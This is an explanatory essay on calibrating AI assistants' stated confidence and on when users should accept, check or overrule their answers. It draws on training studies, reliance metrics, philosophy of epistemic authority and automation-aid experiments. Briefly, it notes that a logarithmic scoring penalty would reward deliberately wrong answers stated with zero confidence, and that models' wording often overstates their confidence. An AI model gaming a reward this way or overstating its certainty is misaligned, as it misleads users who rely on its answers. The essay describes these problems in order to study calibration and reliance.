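For an answer with probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, which gives a reward of p². The model therefore does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence would avoid the penalty but earn nothing. With a logarithmic penalty, that deliberate mistake would score better than an answer with an honest 50% chance, which would gain 0.5 on average for being right but lose 0.69 to the penalty.

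Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which made many questions impossible to answer with certainty.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

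The model in the second row was right 63% of the time. If it claimed certainty about every answer, it would get an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other question sets, all outside the model's training data, the ECE was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. That is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average can still mislead its users badly.

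Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason the method falls short. Before this training, the three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on the responses it produces, so a model that almost always states 95% rarely gets feedback on stating 40%. Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model already states a confidence level limits how strongly training pushes it toward that level. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

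One solution is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale first. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is 60%. The model then practises stating these targets, with an equal number of examples for each confidence level. It learns to state low confidence from its wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning.

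With this preparation, the ECE on general questions fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but the AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Wang and colleagues tried the preparation with five training methods, and none achieved an AUROC above 0.74 on these questions, which are mostly factual. On mathematics, four of the five reached at least 0.85. This may be because a model can check its own calculation for flaws but has no working to check when it invents a date.

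*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise reports that such training reduces confident errors without making reasoning less accurate, and attributes this to a signal already in the pretrained model. If that is right, training brings out an existing signal and can't make a model less confident in answers for which the signal is missing.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

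Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to show how much discrimination an assistant would need if it avoided errors by abstaining. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew confidence scores that overlapped between right and wrong answers about as much as in real models. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining problem had to come from poor discrimination. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. The simulated assistant withheld every answer below a confidence threshold, which they raised until only 5% of all questions got a wrong answer.

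By the time it met the 5% target, the assistant was withholding 52% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would start with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and end with 360 right and 50 wrong. About 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions, including those it no longer answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers. This loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, and Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

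Actual models may do better than the simulation. On SimpleQA, a consistency check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds and its right answers by only about a seventh. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, the same cut in errors would remove more than a third of the right answers. Yona and colleagues also plotted the results of earlier leading models and found none that combined high accuracy with few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer, with about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. It leads the factual-recall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But this was a different test, and the scores don't show how many right answers the model withheld.

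### Doubt that reflects the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that models should answer more often but say when they are unsure. Suppose an assistant is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it abstains, users lose the 60 right answers. If it states all 100 without qualification, users get 40 errors stated as fact. If it adds a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure" to all 100, users get the right answers along with a reason to check.

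Yona and colleagues use the term "faithful uncertainty" for how closely a model's decisiveness matches its internal confidence, answer by answer. Internal confidence is the share of the model's repeated responses that don't contradict the answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the answer being correct, judging by the wording alone. On a scale where 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Yona and colleagues think that models can become more faithful even if they can't get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because a model doesn't need more facts about the world to report its own state.

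One objection to work on getting assistants to express doubt is that it will distract developers from making models more knowledgeable. Proponents reply that the two goals complement each other and that developers already have strong incentives to add knowledge. Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Proponents reply that an assistant can mark a single doubtful date without hedging everything else, though experiments are needed to find out how people respond to such signals.

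The third objection is that models may contain a reliable internal representation of truth that better probes could find, in which case developers shouldn't settle for models that express doubt honestly. Yona and colleagues are sceptical, because existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions, but they accept that the search is worthwhile. Their proposal would still be useful if the search succeeded, since a model would need a way to express what the probes found.

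A more serious problem is that a faithful expression of doubt isn't necessarily calibrated. If post-training makes a model give the same answer 90% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time, a faithful report would state 90%, which describes the model accurately but overstates the chance that the date is right. Yona and colleagues also worry that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, without detecting its own uncertainty. That habit might still be quite useful to the voter, since the model would hedge about the drainage board.

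### Whether the words have stable meanings

A model that uses "perhaps" differently from people could still be informative if it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, which they estimated by checking whether repeated responses contradicted each other.

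The phrases kept their meanings fairly well within one set of questions but less well across sets. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict GPT-5's internal confidence in a sentence, they were off by 0.11 within a set and by 0.26 on a different set. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for similar levels of confidence, which makes small errors easier to achieve.

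Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order on different sets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So a user can learn something from whether these models hedge at all, but much less from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly".

People also take some phrases to express more certainty than a model's accuracy supports. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They also calculated which probabilities would best fit GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions. People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the best fit for GPT-4o was 36%. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% and 68%.

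These figures come from whether GPT-4o's answers were right, not from its internal confidence, so they don't show what it "means" by the phrases. Some also look unreliable. "Likely" got exactly zero, and three phrases got the same 36%, which suggests the model used some of them only a few times. But the general mismatch matters in practice. On one set of school mathematics problems, ranking GPT-4o's answers by the human meanings of its words gave an AUROC of 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound more certain than its right ones.

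### Confident errors

Suppose a county moved its registration deadline after developers collected an assistant's training data, and every document in that data gives the old date. The assistant will give the old date each time someone asks, with high token probabilities, and will judge that answer to be true. If it states 99% confidence, it will be reporting its internal state faithfully. It can also be perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred answers given with that confidence should be wrong.

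Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. An assistant can get that knowledge by searching the web, and they recommend that it use its own uncertainty to decide when to search. This saves effort on facts that don't change, but an assistant that searched only when in doubt would never look up the deadline it was confidently wrong about. It should search for election dates even when it is sure of them.

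## When to accept, check or overrule an answer

If the assistant hasn't searched for the deadline, or the voter doubts what it found, she can look up the date herself. Whether this is worth doing depends on the chance p that the answer is wrong, the chance d that checking catches the error, the loss L if she acts on a wrong answer, and the time, effort and money c that checking takes.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c, and an error still gets past her with probability p × (1 − d), so her expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

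p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss she can expect the check to prevent. The rule assumes that when she catches an error she also finds the correct answer, and that checking never makes her give up a correct answer.

### Which answers to check

Suppose the voter asks the assistant the 900 common questions, of which it gets 9 wrong, and the 100 obscure ones, of which it gets 41 wrong. Acting on a wrong answer costs her $200, and a check costs $5 and catches 90% of errors. She should accept the answer to a common question, because checking it prevents an expected loss of $1.80 (0.01 × 0.9 × $200), less than the $5 the check costs. For an obscure question, the check prevents an expected loss of $73.80 (0.41 × 0.9 × $200), so she should check the answer.

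| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors she acts on | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | $0 | 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Check 100 questions at random | $500 | 45.5 | $9,100 | $9,600 |
| Check everything | $5,000 | 5 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Check only the 100 obscure questions | $500 | 13.1 | $2,620 | $3,120 |

In this example, knowing where the errors fall is worth more than knowing how many there are. If she knows only that the average error rate is 5%, she should check everything, because each check costs $5 and prevents $9 of expected loss. A more precise average wouldn't help her, since she should do the same at any rate above about 2.8% ($5 divided by 0.9 × $200). If she doesn't know the average but knows that most errors are in obscure questions, she can cut her costs to $3,120.

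Being able to tell the two kinds of question apart is worth even more than halving the assistant's error rate on both. With the rates halved, a user who couldn't tell them apart would do best never to check, and would still lose $5,000. All this depends on the errors being so unevenly spread. If both kinds of question had an error rate of 5%, telling them apart would be useless.

The stakes matter as much as the error rate. If a mistake costs $2,000, the user should check any answer with more than a 0.28% chance of being wrong, including the common ones. If a mistake costs $20, the threshold is 28%.

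People can easily overestimate d, the share of errors that a check catches. Asking the assistant again usually won't expose an outdated deadline, and a second assistant trained on the same web pages may give the same wrong date. If asking again catches only 5% of errors, doing so isn't worth $5 even for the drainage-board election. The state's election website is a much better check because its errors have different causes.

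Developers can also make answers easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations improve people's decisions only if they help people verify the answer. If a program answers that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace the path much faster than she could solve the maze. She can likewise use a passage from a trusted source to check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may call the film terrible in the last paragraph.

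Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five of them, and in all five the explanations let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, so this is more a pattern in past results than a test of the theory. Still, it suggests that a link to the official deadline will help the voter more than a paragraph on how the assistant chose the date.

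Checking only the answers to obscure questions also reduces the amount of monitoring. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) treats appropriate reliance as the main goal and trust as a measure of how efficiently a person achieves it.

### When the voter disagrees

Suppose the voter already has an opinion on each yes-or-no question she asks, such as whether her state allows registration on election day. The assistant is right 95% of the time, she is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 76% of cases (0.95 × 0.80), both are wrong in 1%, only the assistant is right in 19%, and only the voter is right in 4%.

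She and the assistant disagree in 23% of cases, and the assistant is right in 19 of those 23, or about 83%. If she has no other information, she should follow the assistant every time. If she kept her own answer in a random third of their disagreements, her accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

Her opinion is still useful for deciding when to check. The chance that the assistant is wrong is 17% when they disagree and 1.3% when they agree. With the same costs as before, a check prevents about $31 of expected loss after a disagreement and only $2.34 after an agreement. Over 1,000 such questions, checking only the disagreements would cost her $3,950 in total, compared with $6,000 for checking everything. But she has to form her opinion before she reads the assistant's answer, or it will no longer be independent.

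Errors often aren't independent. For example, the voter and the assistant may have learned the rules from the same outdated leaflet. If she made every mistake the assistant makes, as well as her own, the assistant would be right whenever they disagreed, but the answers they agreed on would be right only 94% of the time, compared with 98.7% if their errors were independent. If they never made the same mistake, every answer they agreed on would be right, and the assistant would be right in 80% of their disagreements. So with these accuracies, she should normally defer to the assistant when they disagree, whether or not their errors are independent.

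The accuracies compared must be for the kind of question at hand, as with the oncologist who could recognise an easy case. If the voter sits on the drainage board and is right about its elections 95% of the time, while the assistant is right 59% of the time, she should overrule it when they disagree.

### Broken legs

A user may also know something about a single case that the assistant doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula with a good record predicts that a certain professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who has just heard that the professor broke a leg should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs, and the broken leg matters more than everything the formula does include.

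The voter would be in the same position if she had a letter from the county clerk, dated this week, saying that a court had moved the deadline. But the calculation already includes a vague memory that the deadline was later last time, because hunches like that are part of how she gets 80% of questions right. When she and the assistant disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 that the assistant is right. To reverse those odds, she needs new evidence that is more than 4.75 times as likely if she is right as if the assistant is. The clerk's letter easily meets that standard, which a hunch rarely does.

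Users may mistakenly treat a case as an exception and overrule the assistant. On yes-or-no questions, a user who is right in fewer than half of the cases she treats as exceptions would do better never to overrule it.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes how to defer to an adviser while still using evidence the adviser lacks. Someone who treats an adviser as a "guru" believes roughly what she expects the adviser would believe if given that evidence too. A sensible user of the formula would change the prediction on hearing about the leg. The voter can tell the assistant about the letter, which isn't possible with a formula. If the assistant then changes its answer, it probably hadn't taken the letter into account, though it might also give way to a user who is mistaken.

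### Whether an authority's word replaces other reasons

Some philosophers think a person shouldn't weigh an authority's word against her own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. In her example, a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief similarly gives a layperson a preemptive reason, which replaces her other reasons on the topic instead of adding to them. The layperson still remembers those other reasons but doesn't use them.

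The main argument for preemption is about track records. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes Raz's version. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does and has no other relevant information. If she gives the authority's view extra weight but sometimes still follows her own, her error rate stays higher than the authority's in the cases where she follows her own. She can match the authority only by always following it. The voter's drop from 95% to 90% is an example.

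Zagzebski also compares people with rats. When a green light flashes 75% of the time, people asked to predict the colour tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right in only 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose green, so they are right in 75% of cases.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, defends preemption but rejects this argument for it. Raz's original case was about whether to sell some shares, where not deciding amounts to not selling. But a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the voter suspends judgment whenever she and the assistant disagree, she ends up with 76 true beliefs and 1 false one per hundred questions, instead of the 95 true and 5 false she would have if she always followed it. Always following the assistant therefore isn't the best way to avoid error. But by suspending judgment she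 gives up 19 true beliefs to avoid 4 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is at least 4.75 times as bad as a true one is good.

Lackey thinks preemption is wrong altogether. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else she knows on the subject, it is rational for her to believe him. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone isn't an authority, as when a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that the claim seems outrageous only in light of other things the patient knows, so the patient must still be weighing evidence. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. And someone who has ignored all other evidence for years has little else to rely on if she loses faith in her authority.

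Lackey also denies that track records support preemption. Someone who considers her own reasons but always gives an authority's word more weight will do just as well as someone who ignores her own reasons. She would do even better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. Lackey therefore thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with our other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses.

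Hexsel replies in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople can rarely know that an expert is wrong, and that they are often certain of things because they know so little. A claim that seems absurd can also be true. Grundmann gives the example in *Preemptive Authority* of a rope that fits tightly around the equator. Adding 12 metres to the rope would let it sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost no gap. A layperson who rejected every answer that seemed absurd would reject this one.

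Grundmann proposes that an authority's word replaces only reasons within the authority's field. A patient could then reject advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, because it takes no medical knowledge to see that nobody can swallow more than one pill a second. Hexsel adds that evidence still counts if the layperson has reason to think the authority ignored it, which covers broken-leg cases. With these exceptions, the two sides would give the voter much the same advice about the clerk's letter, but they still disagree about hunches. Lackey would give a hunch some weight, while Hexsel argues that giving it any would move the voter's confidence away from a figure she has reason to think is more accurate.

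*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, a later paper by Lackey, objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against experts who abuse their position. In one of its cases, as Hexsel describes it, a gynaecologist assures a patient that a procedure is standard practice when he is assaulting her. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and that the patient has good reason to think the gynaecologist doesn't believe what he is telling her. An assistant's statements can also misrepresent its best estimate, even when it isn't lying. Its wording often expresses more confidence than its repeated answers support, so a voter who adopts that confidence will be more certain than the assistant's answers justify.

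### Whether a track record makes an assistant an authority

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems can count as authorities because they are more reliable than people in their field, even if they have no beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy gives an AI genuine expertise, or that people have a duty to rely on it. The voter needs to know only whether the assistant's record is a reason to set aside what she knows. It could be one even if the assistant isn't an expert, so she doesn't have to settle this disagreement.

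The case for preemption assumes that the authority has already considered whatever the layperson knows. As Grundmann points out, experts have typically looked at all the relevant evidence, including the layperson's. An assistant's error rate doesn't show that its answer to a particular question takes all that evidence into account. An assistant may be right 95% of the time and still have no information about this week's court ruling. Lange worries that people will assume an accurate system has taken their reasons into account when it hasn't.

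The assistant's being more accurate than the user isn't enough to justify belief either. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al isn't justified in believing what Sue tells him just because his own guess would be worse. He needs reason to think Sue has good grounds for her answer. The voter's own guess about the drainage-board deadline may have only a 5% chance of being right, compared with 59% for the assistant's date. If she can't check, she should act on the assistant's date because it is the best she has, but she shouldn't simply believe it.

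Lange's own proposal is that people should defer to a reliable AI by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. The question is outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The drainage-board question falls under the first and perhaps the second, and the clerk's letter under the fourth. The rule is sensible, but it leaves open how strong a reason must be and what to do instead of deferring. The checking rule and the odds of 19 to 4 help with both. A measured track record makes deferring to the assistant a good default on questions like those in the test, but the voter still needs her other knowledge to recognise the exceptions.

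### How experiments measure appropriate reliance

Researchers have traditionally measured whether people rely on AI appropriately by counting how often they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This method can't distinguish a person who changed her mind because of the advice from one who already agreed with it.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a solution in 2023, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes. Participants answer first on their own, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. The researchers calculate two rates:

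- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

A person with perfect judgment would score 100% on both rates. The rates measure what people did but not how well they could have done with the information they had.

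Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own)

She overrelies if her γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and underrelies if it is lower. But she can follow the AI as often as the rational decision-maker does and still choose the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues therefore split her losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and is calculated as if she chose the occasions as well as possible. Discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong occasions.

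Suppose the voter and the assistant answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions with the accuracies above, so they disagree on 230. She has dealt with the issue before in 50 of these, and is right in 36 of those 50. In the other 180, she is right in only 4. The rational policy is to overrule the assistant in the 50 and follow it in the 180.

| What she does when they disagree | RAIR | RSR | Final answers right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
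|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules in the 50 familiar cases | 93% | 90% | 972 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the assistant | 100% | 0% | 950 | 22 | 0 |
| Overrules in 50 random cases | 78% | 22% | 917 | 0 | 55 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 100% | 800 | 172 | 0 |

The losses here are counted in right answers. Guo and colleagues divide them by the most right answers that a rational combination of person and AI could add to what the better of the two would get alone, which is 22 in this example. The voter who overrules the assistant at random has exactly the right level of reliance but gets fewer answers right than the voter who always follows it. Telling her to rely on it more or less wouldn't address her problem, which is that she can't tell when it is likely to be wrong.

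The traditional method can even suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose she follows the assistant in a random 90% of their disagreements. She gets 65 final answers wrong, 46 because she accepted wrong advice and 19 because she rejected right advice. She seems to rely on the assistant too much, but if she always followed it, she would make only 50 mistakes. Guo and colleagues report that researchers have found this contradiction in real experiments, where people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they accepted its wrong answers.

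If an AI is usually right, people can improve their score for appropriate reliance just by following its advice more often, without getting any better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0% of the time) and with them (37.7%).

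Researchers haven't agreed on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews three main approaches, which can classify the same behaviour differently. If a person and an AI are both wrong at first and the person then changes to the right answer, the traditional approach counts this as appropriate reliance, Schemmer's leaves it out, and the third classes it as "beneficial under-reliance". Results from experiments that use different measures are therefore hard to compare.

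### Reasonable choices that turn out badly

Judging decisions only by their outcomes can also make reasonable ones look like mistakes. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, following the AI is clearly the right choice. But in the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong, that choice counts as overreliance under a measure based only on outcomes. In another of their examples, two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. The same decision on both applications then counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other.

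Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance. By that standard, a person relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its advice when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. What she should expect depends on what she knows. She may know only how well the AI has performed in the past, or she may also know which kinds of cases it is more likely to get wrong, as photographers know that automatic exposure often fails in snow.

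Outcome grading can be too generous as well. If the voter always sides with herself out of stubbornness, she will be right in 40 of the 230 disagreements, and outcome grading will count each of those as appropriate. Strategy grading will count them as mistakes unless she had a good reason to overrule. Strategy grading is harder to apply, because researchers have to work out what a person could reasonably have expected from the information she had and whether she should have looked for more.

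If the voter follows the checking rule, she will accept all 900 answers to common questions, and 9 of them will be wrong. But checking all 900 would cost her $4,500 and prevent an expected loss of only $1,620.

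## Whether telling people the error rate changes their reliance

The checking rule works only for a voter who knows roughly how often the assistant is wrong. A company or an independent tester can tell her, but she may ignore the number, misread it, or forget it after a run of good answers. Researchers studied what people do with such numbers long before AI assistants existed, mostly by telling some participants how accurate a machine was and leaving others to guess.

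Even someone who uses a single error rate perfectly can get only so much out of it. Let h be the voter's own accuracy, a the assistant's accuracy, and γ the share of their disagreements in which she follows the assistant. If she chooses those occasions at random, her final accuracy is

h + γ(a − h)

Suppose again that she is right 80% of the time and the assistant 95%. If she follows it in half of their disagreements, 87.5% of her final answers are right. If she learns its accuracy and starts following it in 90% of disagreements, 93.5% are right. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, she accepts 76 more of the assistant's right answers, but also 16 more of its wrong ones.

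Knowing the error rate has brought her reliance closer to the right level, but the rate can't by itself help her find the assistant's mistakes, because it is the same for every answer. An experiment on disclosure should therefore measure both whether people moved toward relying on whichever is more accurate, themselves or the assistant, and whether they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Most experiments measure the first much better than the second.

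### Automated aids

The older evidence comes from psychologists and engineers who study people working with alarms, detectors and cockpit displays. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues report three studies in which students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

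Explaining why the aid made mistakes increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. This makes sense, because the reason for mistakes contains no information about how common they are. It only makes each mistake less alarming, which corrects an overreaction if the aid is good but removes a useful warning if it is bad.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews several experiments in which participants were told about an aid's error rate. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet's group, half of the participants learned how many errors their aid had made, and they favoured the aid more as a result, whether it was a machine or a person. In a 2016 study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, however, what participants read about an aid's accuracy didn't affect how often they followed it. They ran a simulated warehouse over two or four days with an aid that was right 75% of the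 time. Some had read that it was better than this and some that it was worse. All groups followed it more as the days went by.

Following an aid more often helps only if the aid is reliable enough. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to estimate how reliable it must be. According to Schuler, their synthesis used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people who had an imperfect aid with people who did the same task alone. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in their model. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it.

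Wickens and Colcombe suggest in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better ignoring it. In the formula, this means a is below h but γ stays above zero. An accurate reliability figure could help a lot here if it persuaded people to stop using the aid.

The 70% figure is an average over many tasks, though, and should not be used as a general standard. An assistant's accuracy should be compared with how well the person would do alone. An assistant that gets only 59% of obscure election questions right can still help a voter who would otherwise be guessing.

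In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, instructor pilots in a flight simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft, using an aid that advised them on how to respond. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence level, which changed with conditions. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. The overall figure gave all the pilots some reason to doubt the aid, and the changing confidence level also indicated when to act on that doubt.

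### False alarms and misses

An overall error rate also combines mistakes that have different effects. In Schuler's example, an aid monitors 100 events, 40 of them real threats. It sounds an alarm for 32 of the threats and 24 of the harmless events.

| | Real threat | No threat | How often the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 24 | 57% |
| No alarm | 8 | 36 | 82% |
| All events | 40 | 60 | 68% |

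Someone who knows only that the aid is right 68% of the time will tend to trust its alarms too much and its silence too little.

After many false alarms, people respond to alarms less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. After misses, they can no longer assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, so they keep watching the raw data themselves and have less attention for anything else.

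Dixon and Wickens compared the effects of false alarms and misses in a 2006 study using simulated flights. Participants flew missions while an aid monitored the gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. In one group the aid added five false alarms, and in another it made five misses, so it was 67% reliable in both. False alarms mainly hurt performance on the gauges, while misses hurt the other tasks. In a 2007 study by the same group, with aids that were 60% reliable, the effects overlapped. Misses made people less willing to trust the aid when it was silent. False alarms did too, and also made people less willing to act on its alarms. People whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse on a separate tracking task than people with no aid at all.

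Misses can be worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a warning system for nearby air traffic that was right 75% of the time. The pilots did better when it produced four false alarms for every miss than when the two were equally common. When a miss could lead to a collision, it is reasonable to accept some unnecessary alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

People also cope better with false alarms when they can check whether an alarm is genuine. In experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in 2014, participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were genuine. When most alarms were false and participants couldn't check them, they ignored many. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more work. But when their workload was heavier, they again ignored many alarms.

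The same distinction applies to an AI assistant. If the voter has moved across town and asks whether she needs to update her registration, a wrong "yes" would make her fill in an unnecessary form, while a wrong "no" could keep her from voting. Two assistants could both get 5% of such questions wrong, and one could still be much more dangerous if more of its errors were wrong "no"s.

It matters which figure people receive. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants in a flight simulation what share of faults the automation caught (its hit rate), but this didn't improve their performance. In 2009, Wang and colleagues gave participants a device for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. Its "friend" response was always right, but "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. Participants who learned how reliable the "unknown" response was relied on the device more appropriately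 than those who didn't.

There is good reason to expect the second kind of figure to be better, although this contrast doesn't prove it because the tasks were very different. An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is that there is a threat, whereas a hit rate is the chance that a threat will set off the alarm. In Schuler's example the hit rate is 80%, but only 57% of the alarms are genuine. If only 40 events in 1,000 were threats, the same aid would still have a hit rate of 80%, but it would produce 32 genuine alarms and 384 false ones, so fewer than 8% of its alarms would be genuine.

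Even experts find it hard to convert a test's error rates into the chance that a particular result is right. In a 1998 study, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors got 10% of the cases right when the information was given as percentages, and 46% when it was given as counts of patients.

In Schuler's experiment, participants adjusted to the automation mainly through feedback on each trial. They adjusted slightly faster if they also had information about how reliable its alarms and silences were. When people get that much feedback, disclosing the error rate mostly helps them adjust sooner.

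### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three large experiments on AI advice. In the first, 1,994 Americans predicted whether people at 40 speed-dating meetings would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others got no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 model predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from the stated accuracy.

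These statements were also true. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 other speed daters, and the models made identical predictions in the 40 cases.

Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those who were told 60% or 70%, or were given no figure. The effect was modest, with stated accuracy explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

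Halfway through, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. If the model had been right in all of the first 20 cases, people who had read 90% still followed it more than people who had read 60%. If it had been right in only 55% of them, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, 50% and 90%, and the stated figure had an effect whatever the model's accuracy had been so far.

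Yin and colleagues call the second figure "observed accuracy", but participants only read it on a screen and got no feedback on individual predictions. The experiments therefore compare two disclosed rates, one from 500 earlier cases and one from 20 recent ones. The first is much more precise, with a margin of error under 3 percentage points at 90%, compared with about 18 points for a rate of 80% on 20 cases.

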